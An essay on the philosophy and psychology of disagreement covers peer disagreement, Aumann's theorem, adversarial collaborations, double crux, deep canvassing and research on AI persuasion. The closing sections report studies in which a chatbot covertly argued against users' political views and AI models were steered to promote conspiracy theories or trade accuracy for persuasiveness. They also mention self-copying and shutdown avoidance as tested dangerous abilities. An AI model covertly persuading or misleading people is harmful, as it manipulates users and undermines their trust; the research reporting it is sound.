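In one of her examples, people watch a short video, read data on whether pets help chronically ill patients, and become convinced that they do. The experimenters then reveal that the video contained hidden cues that pushed half of the participants towards this reading of the data. A participant can't reasonably reply that she must have been in the other half because the data were compelling, since the cues would have made them seem compelling anyway. The experimenters might have seen hidden cues too, but they have no evidence of this and can go on believing what they did before.

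Vavova concludes that people should lower their confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or their arguments for it. She rejects a stricter rule that would also require them to have independent reason to think they are not mistaken. Nobody could follow that rule for all their beliefs at once, because someone who set them all aside would have nothing left to judge with.

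Her rule goes against Cohen. He thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good places to learn philosophy, but the two led students to opposite conclusions. If there is a right answer, one of them led students astray, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. The verdict would be different if he had known, for example, that Quine was so charismatic that Harvard students followed him blindly, while Oxford's A. J. Ayer was too dull to have that effect.

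The same reasoning applies to the Presbyterian twin. If, leaving theology aside, she thinks her sister's home was as good a place as her own to learn the truth about God, she should become less sure of her religious beliefs. She might answer that only Presbyterian homes teach the true faith, but that assumes what is in dispute.

### Evidence, or only a conclusion

Cohen accepted that we can reasonably keep some beliefs even if another upbringing would have given us different ones. A man who learned as a child that the earth is round would have believed it was flat if he had grown up among people who thought so. This need not bother him, because he has overwhelming grounds for thinking it is round.

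So the fact that someone would have believed otherwise can't be a problem in itself. If Ines had drawn Paul's poker chips, she would have put the chance of the red bag at 16% instead of 97%. That is no reason to doubt the chips she did draw, though it is a good reason to ask Paul about his. Now suppose that Lena is also 97% sure of the red bag, but only because her family told her so, and they say "red" whichever bag it is. Their word has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it gives her no evidence about the bag, so she should be at 50%.

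You can tell these cases apart by asking whether the upbringing would have taught the same belief even if it were false. Suppose 80% of a school's students would accept some theory if it were true. If 80% would also accept it if it were false, a student's own acceptance is no evidence either way. If only 20% would, her acceptance is evidence for the theory, with a likelihood ratio of 4.

Most people have never checked the shape of the earth and believe what a teacher told them. The teaching is still second-hand evidence, because it goes back to people who did check, and schools would teach something else if those people had found something else. But a London upbringing would probably have produced Churchmen whether or not the church's doctrines were true, so being taught those doctrines in London is little evidence that they are true.

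The Churchman may also have learned arguments for his faith. Cohen considered the reply that people know the case for their own side in more depth, and so can rightly dismiss most attacks on it as superficial. That was his own experience with critics of socialism. But people on the other side know their own case in depth too, and have the same experience. Richard Chappell's blog post *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* (2008) argues that if the two sides' reasons are equally weighty and each side merely knows its own better, realising this should undermine Cohen's belief at once.

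Religious experiences raise a similar problem. Cohen thought that if Catholic experiences tend to happen in Catholic homes and Protestant ones in Protestant homes, both groups should be wary of what their experiences seem to show, though he did not dismiss such experiences as evidence.

This distinction settles many cases, but not Cohen's own, because Oxford and Harvard students had seen much the same arguments and weighed them differently.

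### When the evidence permits two views

Perhaps both groups of students were reasonable. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, defends permissivism, the claim that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational response. Palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, for example, have read the same papers, and it seems harsh to call all but one camp irrational. In her account, people can have different but equally reasonable standards for weighing evidence, or in Bayesian terms, different but equally reasonable priors.

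Schoenfield applies this to a woman who comes to believe in God after much thought, then learns that she would have become an atheist on the same evidence if she had grown up elsewhere. Schoenfield assumes that the evidence about God permits both views. If so, the woman's community gave her one reasonable set of standards and another community would have given her a different one, so she may keep her belief.

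One objection is that her belief might still be false. Schoenfield answers by imagining a man alone in a cave who considers the arguments about God with perfect care and comes to believe in God. He knows that someone equally careful could have reached the opposite view. If he sets aside his own reasoning, he has no more reason than the woman to expect that he got it right. So if this worry were enough to make her give up her belief, he would have to give up his too, although nothing influenced him. Nobody could then hold any belief on which reasonable people may differ, and permissivism would be false.

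Schoenfield is less sure about Cohen, who came to Oxford as an adult with standards of his own. Those standards may already have favoured one answer. If Oxford changed his mind anyway, it may have led him to reason in a way he would reject.

In *Lucky to be rational* (2008), the philosopher Adam Elga makes this the test for every case. He compares Cohen to a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is flying high enough to be short of oxygen. Lack of oxygen impairs judgment without warning, so she should doubt her calculation even if it is right. Cohen should likewise doubt himself if Oxford students accept local experts' arguments too readily by the students' own standards. If Oxford instead gave its students different standards, which they apply perfectly, Elga thinks the discovery gives Cohen no new reason for doubt.

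Elga supports this with the story of Jill, whose parents tossed a coin when she was a baby to decide whether she would get a treatment that makes arguments for God seem more persuasive. Jill can learn this and take everything into account, including the treatment, but she will still have some opinion about God and know that it came partly from the coin toss. If it were never reasonable to stand by such an opinion, no reasonable person could find out that a coin toss had shaped their judgment, which Elga considers absurd.

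Schoenfield thinks beliefs from early childhood are safer than later ones because a person's other beliefs have formed around them and are less likely to conflict with them. But thorough indoctrination would make beliefs fit together just as well, which is awkward for permissivism. Her defence of the religious woman also assumes, without argument, that the evidence about God permits both views. Vavova adds that people who accept permissivism can still discover that they have broken their own standards, and that an irrelevant influence may be a sign that a belief is false even if the belief is rational.

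### Disagreeing with an equal

The people who would have shaped your beliefs if you had been raised differently are mostly real, and you can meet them. Philosophers call someone an epistemic peer if they are as well informed as you are about a question and as good at judging it. In 2007 David Christensen described friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, while another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen thinks the first should become much less sure of $43, because he has no reason apart from his own calculation to think that his friend made the mistake.

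Elga argued for the same view that year. Suppose two line judges are each right 80% of the time and judge independently. One calls a ball in and the other calls it out. The calls have likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4 in favor of the ball being in, which cancel, so an onlooker learns nothing about whether it was in. The judge who called it in has no reason to give his own call more weight than his colleague's.

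Thomas Kelly, whose work on selective scrutiny Dorst built on, objects that this ignores the original evidence. In his 2010 example, two people have evidence that supports a probability of 30%, but one misreads it as supporting 70% and the other 90%. If they meet in the middle, they end up at 80%, and averaging two mistakes doesn't seem to make that reasonable. In 2005 Kelly had argued that someone who has judged the evidence correctly need not change their belief at all when a peer misjudges it. He later accepted that a peer's opinion counts as one piece of evidence among others.

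Kelly's example shows that splitting the difference does not guarantee a rational opinion. The example is less useful to someone in the middle of a disagreement, because people who have misread the evidence usually feel just as sure as people who have read it correctly.

Another worry, which Elga called spinelessness, is that people who always gave way to their peers would have no opinions left on any controversial subject. He replied that opponents on abortion, for instance, usually disagree about many related moral questions too, so neither sees the other as an equally good judge. This lets people keep their convictions, but someone who trusts only those who share their other views could be wrong about all of them and never find out. Schoenfield instead asks whether the evidence permits both answers. Two friends who get different totals for a restaurant bill should both become less sure,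 because only one total can be right, but two people who disagree about God may not have to.

### Agreeing without showing the evidence

A mathematical result seems to support giving way when others disagree with you. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two people follow Bayes' rule, start from the same priors, and have common knowledge of each other's opinions on a question, those opinions must be the same. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's opinion, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

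Surprisingly, they don't need to show each other their evidence. If Ines says only "97%" and Paul says only "16%", Paul can work out that she drew four more red chips than blue, because he knows that she started at even odds and follows Bayes' rule. He multiplies his odds of 9 to 49 by (7/3)⁴ and gets about 5.4 to 1, or 84%. Ines can tell from his 16% that he drew two more blue chips than red, and she also arrives at 84%, the answer they would have reached by combining their chips.

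Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, explain the general proof with two witnesses, John and Mary, who each glimpse a car speeding away. Suppose it is common knowledge that John estimates its age at five years and Mary at three. Now consider all the possible situations in which that is common knowledge:

- In every one of them, whatever John saw, he estimates five years. So someone with John's prior who knew only that the real situation was one of these should also estimate five.
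- By the same reasoning, someone with Mary's prior and the same knowledge should estimate three.
- But if John and Mary have the same prior, these two imaginary people have the same prior and the same information, so they can't give different answers.

It also follows that neither can predict which way the other will differ from them next, but real people can. If John says six years and Mary then says three, she can be fairly confident that his next figure will be above three, which suggests that he is not making full use of her opinion.

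Some of Aumann's assumptions are stricter than they need to be. If John and Mary are only nearly certain of each other's honesty and opinions, their estimates can differ, but only slightly. Without a shared prior, however, estimates can stay far apart. Ruth and Sam can tell each other everything and stay at 74% and 26%, because they started with different views of whether the source was truthful.

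### Are most disagreements honest?

In "Are Disagreements Honest?", the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson answer mostly no. They call a disagreement dishonest when people break standards of reasoning that they hold others to, even if nobody lies. People readily criticise a judge who hears a case in which he has an interest, or a school administrator who picks his own son for an award, because they distrust beliefs that favour the believer. But Cowen and Hanson think that most people start with such a belief, that they reason better than others, and because of self-deception don't notice that they do. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the ten leading figures in their field.

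Experiments on the bias blind spot support part of this claim, since they show that people tend to think they are less biased than others. But Moore and Healy found that people often rate themselves below others on hard tasks, and many disputed questions are hard. Cowen and Hanson also didn't test how much disagreement comes from people overrating themselves, so their claim that most of it does is a conjecture.

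The main reply is that people can have different priors without anyone being at fault. Some economists treat a prior like a taste, which nobody has to justify. Others, including Aumann and John Harsanyi, hold that people with the same information should have the same beliefs. Cowen and Hanson point out that if any prior were acceptable, hardly any belief could count as irrational, so almost everyone must accept some limits on priors. They do not try to settle what those limits are, because their charge of dishonesty depends only on the limits people apply to one another.

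Hanson makes another argument, based on where priors come from. Suppose Ruth thinks that she and Sam could just as easily have been given each other's priors, and that which one she got had nothing to do with whether the source is truthful. Then, Hanson argues, she has no reason to prefer her own. If she gave the two priors equal weight, she would put the chance that the source is truthful at 50%, and its statement would not change her beliefs. This argument restates Mill's remark about London and Peking in terms of probability.

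Schoenfield would answer that Ruth has to judge by some standards, and that nobody can justify their most basic standards without relying on them. Ruth could also deny that the two priors were equally likely to be accurate. If her parents had worked with the source for years while Sam's had only heard rumours about it, she could point out to him that her upbringing gave her better evidence.

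## What helps people who disagree find common ground?

People may disagree because they trust different sources, have seen different evidence, have simplified the same evidence differently, want different answers or hold different values. Advice that works for one of these causes can be useless for another. For example, telling Sam that Ruth's parents worked with the source for years, assuming they did, will help only if Ruth and Sam disagree about whether to trust it.

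### Finding out what the disagreement is about

Hana and Omar, who disagree about whether a higher minimum wage eliminates many jobs, could be in any of these positions.

People who disagree may have seen different evidence. Hana knows two café owners who laid off staff after the last increase, and Omar has read a study of towns where employment held steady. If that is their only difference, their views should move closer once they share what they know, as Ines and Paul did with their poker chips.

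Or they may trust different sources. Suppose both have read the same report from a research institute funded by trade unions, and only Omar believes it. As with Ruth and Sam, more reports will not help, but checking the institute's past predictions might.

People who disagree may accept the same studies but simplify them differently. Suppose the studies show that small minimum wage increases eliminate few jobs in rich cities, while large increases eliminate many in poor towns. Omar remembers that increases are harmless, and Hana remembers that they are harmful. They may find that they almost agree if they ask how many jobs a $2 increase would eliminate locally, rather than whether increases eliminate jobs.

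People who disagree may also want different answers. If Omar earns the minimum wage and Hana owns a shop that pays it, each is likely to look harder for flaws in studies whose results they dislike, so swapping studies will help less. They could ask themselves whether they would have accepted a study if it had found the opposite, or agree on a test before either knows the result.

Finally, they may have different values. Suppose they agree that a $2 increase would raise the pay of 98 people in their town and cause two others to lose their jobs. Omar thinks this is worth it and Hana does not. No study of employment can settle that, but they can still compromise on, for example, a smaller increase with help for anyone who loses a job.

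Disputes usually mix several of these causes, and people are too quick to blame wishful thinking. *Motivated open-mindedness* (2016) describes research finding that people tend to escalate conflicts with opponents they suspect of bias. Hana and Omar would do better to compare their evidence first, since it is easier to check than each other's motives.

### Considering the opposite

Telling people to be fair does little to make them fairer. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested two ways to reduce the bias found in the Stanford death penalty experiment five years earlier. Students again rated studies for and against a deterrent effect. The researchers told some students to be as objective as a judge or juror, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This question reduced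 the bias more than the instruction to be objective.

In another experiment, Lord and colleagues adapted the interviews with supposed extraverts and introverts. Materials that drew attention to the opposite possibility again worked better than asking students to be unbiased. This is probably because of the bias blind spot, since people who try to be fair usually think they already are. A specific question gives them something to do differently. However, the researchers had only 150 participants across the two experiments and tested them soon after the instruction.

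The technique also works on experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked car specialists to value a used car after mentioning a price that was too high or too low. The price influenced the specialists less if they first listed arguments against it.

It is less clear that people can learn to do this in general. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues taught people about several biases with a computer game or a video. The game reduced errors on tests of those biases by about a third right afterwards and by about a quarter two to three months later. The video reduced them by about a fifth both times. But the tests resembled the training, and people who know they are in a study of bias may be more careful than usual.

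In 2019 Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge tested whether the training carries over to other problems. They trained 290 graduate students, some before and some after they worked on a business case in an ordinary class. The case was a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Students who had already done the training were less likely to choose the equivalent of launching. This is good evidence for transfer, though the course timetable decided who trained first, so the groups weren't randomly assigned. Hans Korteling and colleagues reviewed the field in 2021 and found only a dozen sound studies of whether the effects of such training last or transfer. They concluded that there was too little evidence that it improves real decisions.

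Shorter lessons may help with judging news. In two experiments described in *How to Train Yourself to Be More Open-Minded*, people became better at telling true information from false after reading a warning about five traps, such as ignoring other viewpoints, and a reminder that most people value weighing evidence carefully. But Mendonça and Gonçalves-Sá (2026) write in *Improving Misinformation Discernment through Training In Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Overconfidence Reduction* that causal evidence for the role of open-minded thinking is still lacking.

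None of these studies brought two opponents together to see whether they agreed more after the training. The training might not bring opponents much closer, since Hana and Omar would still be far apart even if she gave the unwelcome study full weight.

### Rivals who design the test together

People who want different answers can still agree on a fair test. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and settle on the test in advance, usually with a neutral colleague as arbiter. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, credits Kahneman with the idea. But the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez did something similar in 1988, with Edwin Locke as go-between.

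Latham found that people perform as well with assigned goals as with goals they help set, while Erez found that they perform worse with assigned goals. When the two compared their methods, they noticed that Latham's experimenters explained the reason for a goal, while Erez's only announced it. Their joint experiments confirmed that this accounted for most of the difference in their results. Both had worked carefully, but they could not have found the cause by reading only each other's conclusions.

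The best-known case concerns money and happiness. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that happiness rises with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levels off. They used more than 450,000 answers to a survey with yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether people had smiled a lot. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that happiness keeps rising well past $200,000. He had collected 1.7 million reports from 33,391 working Americans, who were prompted on their phones at random moments to rate how they felt, from "very bad" to "very good".

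*Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) describes how Killingsworth and Kahneman settled their disagreement, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. Deaton did not take part. The two men began by agreeing that both results were valid and that Killingsworth's measure was more sensitive. They then looked for a way both could be right, and guessed that only an unhappy minority stops benefiting from higher incomes.

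To test this, they split Killingsworth's data at $100,000, roughly Kahneman's old threshold after inflation, and compared less happy and happier people at each level of income. The table shows how steeply happiness rose with the logarithm of income, so a higher number means a larger gain from the same percentage rise in income.

| Place in the range of happiness | Incomes up to $100,000 | Incomes above $100,000 |
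|---|---|---|
| 5% from the bottom | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 15% from the bottom | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 25% from the bottom | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 35% from the bottom | 1.26 | 1.21 |

For the least happy 15%, the gains almost stopped at $100,000. People in the middle kept gaining at a similar rate, and the happiest gained faster above $100,000 than below it.

The paper identifies an error on each side. Most well-off people had given Kahneman and Deaton the best possible answers, so the questions could distinguish degrees of unhappiness but not degrees of happiness. Similarly, an easy memory test can detect dementia but cannot rank healthy people. Killingsworth had looked only at averages, which hid the flattening among the least happy people. The effects are small. A typical person with a household income of $250,000 scores about five points higher on a 100-point scale than one with $15,000.

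Outsiders were less satisfied. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, calls the new account "conciliatory, but only thinly linked to the presented statistical evidence". Killingsworth and colleagues had taken the threshold from the 2010 study instead of estimating it from the new data. Their method also allowed happiness among the unhappy to jump at $100,000, which fits neither man's theory. When Arslan let the data determine the shape of the curve, the evidence for any flattening was weak and appeared only above $200,000, where there were few people. Bennedsen (2024), in a paper also called *Income and emotional well-being*, likewise places the plateau at around $200,000. The collaboration ended the dispute between Killingsworth and Kahneman, but a solution that lets both sides be right is appealing whatever the data show, so people outside the dispute need to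 check it.

Other collaborations have ended without full agreement. In 2001 Kahneman, Mellers and Ralph Hertwig published the joint study of the conjunction fallacy that Feldman's team later repeated. Hertwig expected the fallacy to disappear when people estimated how many women out of 100 fitted each description, as long as the wording made the meaning of "and" clear. Kahneman expected it to persist with some of these wordings. The fallacy appeared or disappeared depending on the wording and on what else was on the list. This narrowed the dispute, though the two men still explained the results differently.

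*Are conservatives more rigid thinkers?* (Dolan, 2025) describes two large studies that rival researchers ran to test whether conservatives are more rigid thinkers than liberals. Conservatives and people with extreme views were less likely to change their beliefs when they saw new evidence, but the differences were very small.

### Looking for the point that would change your mind

Hana and Omar can work out which experiment they would want to run, even though they can't run it. The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, developed a method for this called double crux. A crux is a belief so important to someone's position that they would change their mind if it turned out to be false. Each person looks for their own cruxes, and then they look together for a belief that is a crux for both of them and that they disagree about. They investigate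 that belief and set the original question aside for a while.

Suppose Omar would stop supporting a higher minimum wage if shops in a state that raised its minimum cut more staff than shops just across the border, and Hana would stop opposing it if they did not. Whether the shops cut more staff is their double crux, and someone may already have studied it. But suppose Hana realises that she would oppose the increase even if no shop cut staff, because she thinks governments should not set wages. Jobs are then not a crux for her, and the two have learned that their dispute is partly about values.

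The evidence for double crux is mostly testimony from people who teach or use it, and there seems to be no controlled trial. The closest thing to a test is a project in which people who disagreed about the dangers of AI spent weeks looking for cruxes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the project, which brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. Half were "concerned" experts, who thought there was a substantial chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or the collapse of civilisation) by 2100. The other half were sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

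Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said their forecasts changed for reasons other than the arguments.

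Misunderstanding does not explain the result well, because each group could summarise the other's arguments. Different expectations about the next few years do not explain it well either. One of the best cruxes was whether a testing organisation such as METR would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, like copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for a typical pair.

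Bayes' rule helps explain why a gap like this is so hard to close. Suppose both sides agree that such a finding would be ten times as probable if catastrophe were coming as if it were not. It would raise someone at 25% to 77% but someone at 0.1% to only 1%, leaving them much further apart in percentage points. Suppose instead that the finding would be a tenth as probable if catastrophe were coming. Their estimates would then fall to about 3% and 0.01%, only about 3 percentage points apart. Evidence would need a likelihood ratio of 999 to bring the sceptic up to 50%.

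The two groups also started from different views of history. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought of what humans had done to large mammals, many of which died out after a more intelligent species arrived. Both views reduced a complicated past to a simple rule, and eight weeks of arguing about AI did not change them. The concerned group also gave more weight to arguments with many theoretical steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, which suggests that trust also played a part.

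The two groups agreed more than their headline forecasts suggest. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing. The Forecasting Research Institute had chosen people who disagreed strongly about a question that nobody could check for decades, so an ordinary argument may be easier to settle. Still, intelligent people spent weeks searching in good faith for a double crux and found only small ones.

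### Misjudging the other side

Many people never start a conversation with someone they disagree with because they expect it to be pointless. Petrova (2026), in *Voters vastly underestimate the open-mindedness of their political rivals*, reports on research led by the psychologist André Mata. In the first two studies, 198 people in Portugal and 402 in Sweden said how willing they were to listen to opposing political views and how willing they thought other people were. Participants thought their opponents were much less open than those opponents said they were. People became more willing to talk to supporters of other parties when researchers told them about this misjudgment. The four studies had 1,320 participants in total, according to RexMolón's *Los votantes subestiman la apertura mental de sus rivales políticos*. Researchers have found similar misjudgments among American partisans and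 in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

The comparison relies on people's descriptions of themselves, which the bias blind spot gives us reason to doubt. Opponents may be less open than they claim, and the people judging them may be partly right. *The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) avoids this problem by studying behaviour. In the study, 1,200 people in Britain, from both sides of three divisive topics, gave reasons for their own position and for the opposite one. Opponents then rated the reasons. People passed if opponents agreed with their reasons for the opposing position at least as much as with reasons from people who held it. Mutual understanding was high on all three topics, so people know their opponents' case better than heated public debate suggests. Those who passed were also more open to their opponents.

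People also underestimate how pleasant it would be to talk to a political rival, as three studies by Kristina Wald and colleagues found (Reynolds, 2024). But people may disapprove when members of their own party listen to rivals. Stafford, in *The costs of being open-minded*, discusses 11 studies by Hussein and Wheeler in which Americans read about a member of their own party talking about politics. People approve of open-mindedness in general, but participants disapproved when the party member was open to someone from the other party. So Hana may have good reason to listen to Omar in private and not in front of her friends.

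### Deep canvassing

In ordinary canvassing, political campaign volunteers find their supporters and urge them to vote. In deep canvassing, as Pace Gallery's *Are you liberal?* explains, they go to people who hold opposing views and listen closely. A canvasser asks what the voter thinks without judging the answer, asks about a time when someone treated the voter unfairly, tells a similar story, and then invites the voter to reconsider.

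The first published trial, in 2014, was based on fabricated data, and the journal *Science* retracted it. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who had helped expose it, then ran their own trial in Miami. Canvassers talked with 501 voters, some about transgender people and the others about recycling. In 2016 they reported that the conversations about transgender people, which lasted about ten minutes, had reduced prejudice against them for at least three months.

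Kalla and Broockman tested which part of the method mattered in three later experiments, published in 2020, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States. In the first, arguments alone did not change attitudes to unauthorised immigrants. The same conversations with an exchange of personal stories improved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, and the change lasted at least four months. With an effect of that size, a random person who had the conversation will have a more favourable attitude than a random person who did not about 52% of the time. This is still a larger effect than most campaigning achieves. When they pooled 49 field experiments in 2018, their best estimate of the persuasive effect of ordinary campaign contact in American general elections was zero.

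Deep canvassing is a form of persuasion, however, and canvassers do not set out to change their own minds about the policy. It may still help people find common ground, because Kalla and Broockman (2022) found that activists who did this work felt less hostile towards voters on the other side afterwards. Careful listening on its own has less certain effects. Itzchakov, Navon and colleagues (2025), in *Harmony in Political Discourse?*, found inconsistent evidence that people were more willing to talk again after someone had listened to them well. The effect was small (0.20) when they combined their experiments.

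Stories worked better than arguments in door-to-door conversations, but plain information also persuaded people in the experiments described earlier. The difference may lie partly in the subject, since prejudice is mainly a feeling and the effect of a policy is a matter of fact. In Yale Alumni Magazine's *Don't argue. Just talk data*, Coppock advises leaving out any mention of what Republicans or Democrats think. Once people hear which party supports a policy, they can ignore the evidence and side with their own.

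### Conversations with AI

Few people know enough facts to answer every point an opponent raises. AI models can, so researchers have used them to test whether facts change people's minds. In a 2024 study, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their evidence. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in three rounds of written conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was no higher two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated one misleading and none false.

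These people might have changed their minds because they deferred to a machine that seemed neutral, or because they enjoyed a patient listener. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two more experiments, with 2,193 people, that removed possible causes one at a time. The conversations still worked when the researchers told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the replies, or told the AI to inform people rather than persuade them. A single tailored message also worked. Only telling the AI to persuade without facts or arguments greatly weakened the effect.

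This result is hard to reconcile with the view that conspiracy believers don't care about evidence. Ordinary corrections may be less persuasive because they attack a theory in general, while the AI could answer the specific reasons each person gave. Costello and colleagues suggest that people might be about as persuasive as the AI if they could supply comparable evidence.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The humans included professional canvassers and champion debaters, who competed for £1,000 bonuses. According to Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, the AI was roughly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to make real donations. Its advantage came from giving more factual information,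 faster than any person could. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length.

Few people sit down for such a conversation in daily life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot to use for ordinary tasks. For some of them, the chatbot secretly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. On a simple question about support for a monthly payment of $1,500, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points,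 respectively.

The hidden arguments mostly failed because they seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of the group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, it was only about 0.06 standard deviations per person, so a few passing remarks did much less than one full discussion. However, the large effect of the full discussion was measured in a survey straight after the conversation, and some of it may fade.

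In the open conversations, the chatbot argued against whatever the person already thought. Supporters of basic income became less keen on it and opponents became keener, so the two groups' views moved closer together, although neither group had learned whether basic income works. A chatbot that argued for each person's existing view might have moved the groups apart, so their agreement reflected the instructions Velez and colleagues had given the chatbot.

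Persuasion can also lead people away from the truth. In 2026, Costello and colleagues reported that GPT-4o could raise belief in conspiracy theories about as much as lower it, depending on which side they told it to argue. It became much less able to promote the theories when they told it to use only accurate information. In a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made AI models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. People respond to what looks like evidence, and they can rarely check it during a short conversation.

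A better test of common ground is whether people who start on opposite sides become more accurate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) tested this by asking people with mainstream or sceptical views of COVID-19 to judge claims about the disease. Some heard two AI systems argue opposite sides of a claim, while others talked to a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer only half the time. People who heard the debate judged the claims about 10% more accurately overall. The gain was about 15% for those with mainstream views and about 5% for sceptics who had started out wrong. The debate helped both groups but did not bring them to the same level of accuracy.
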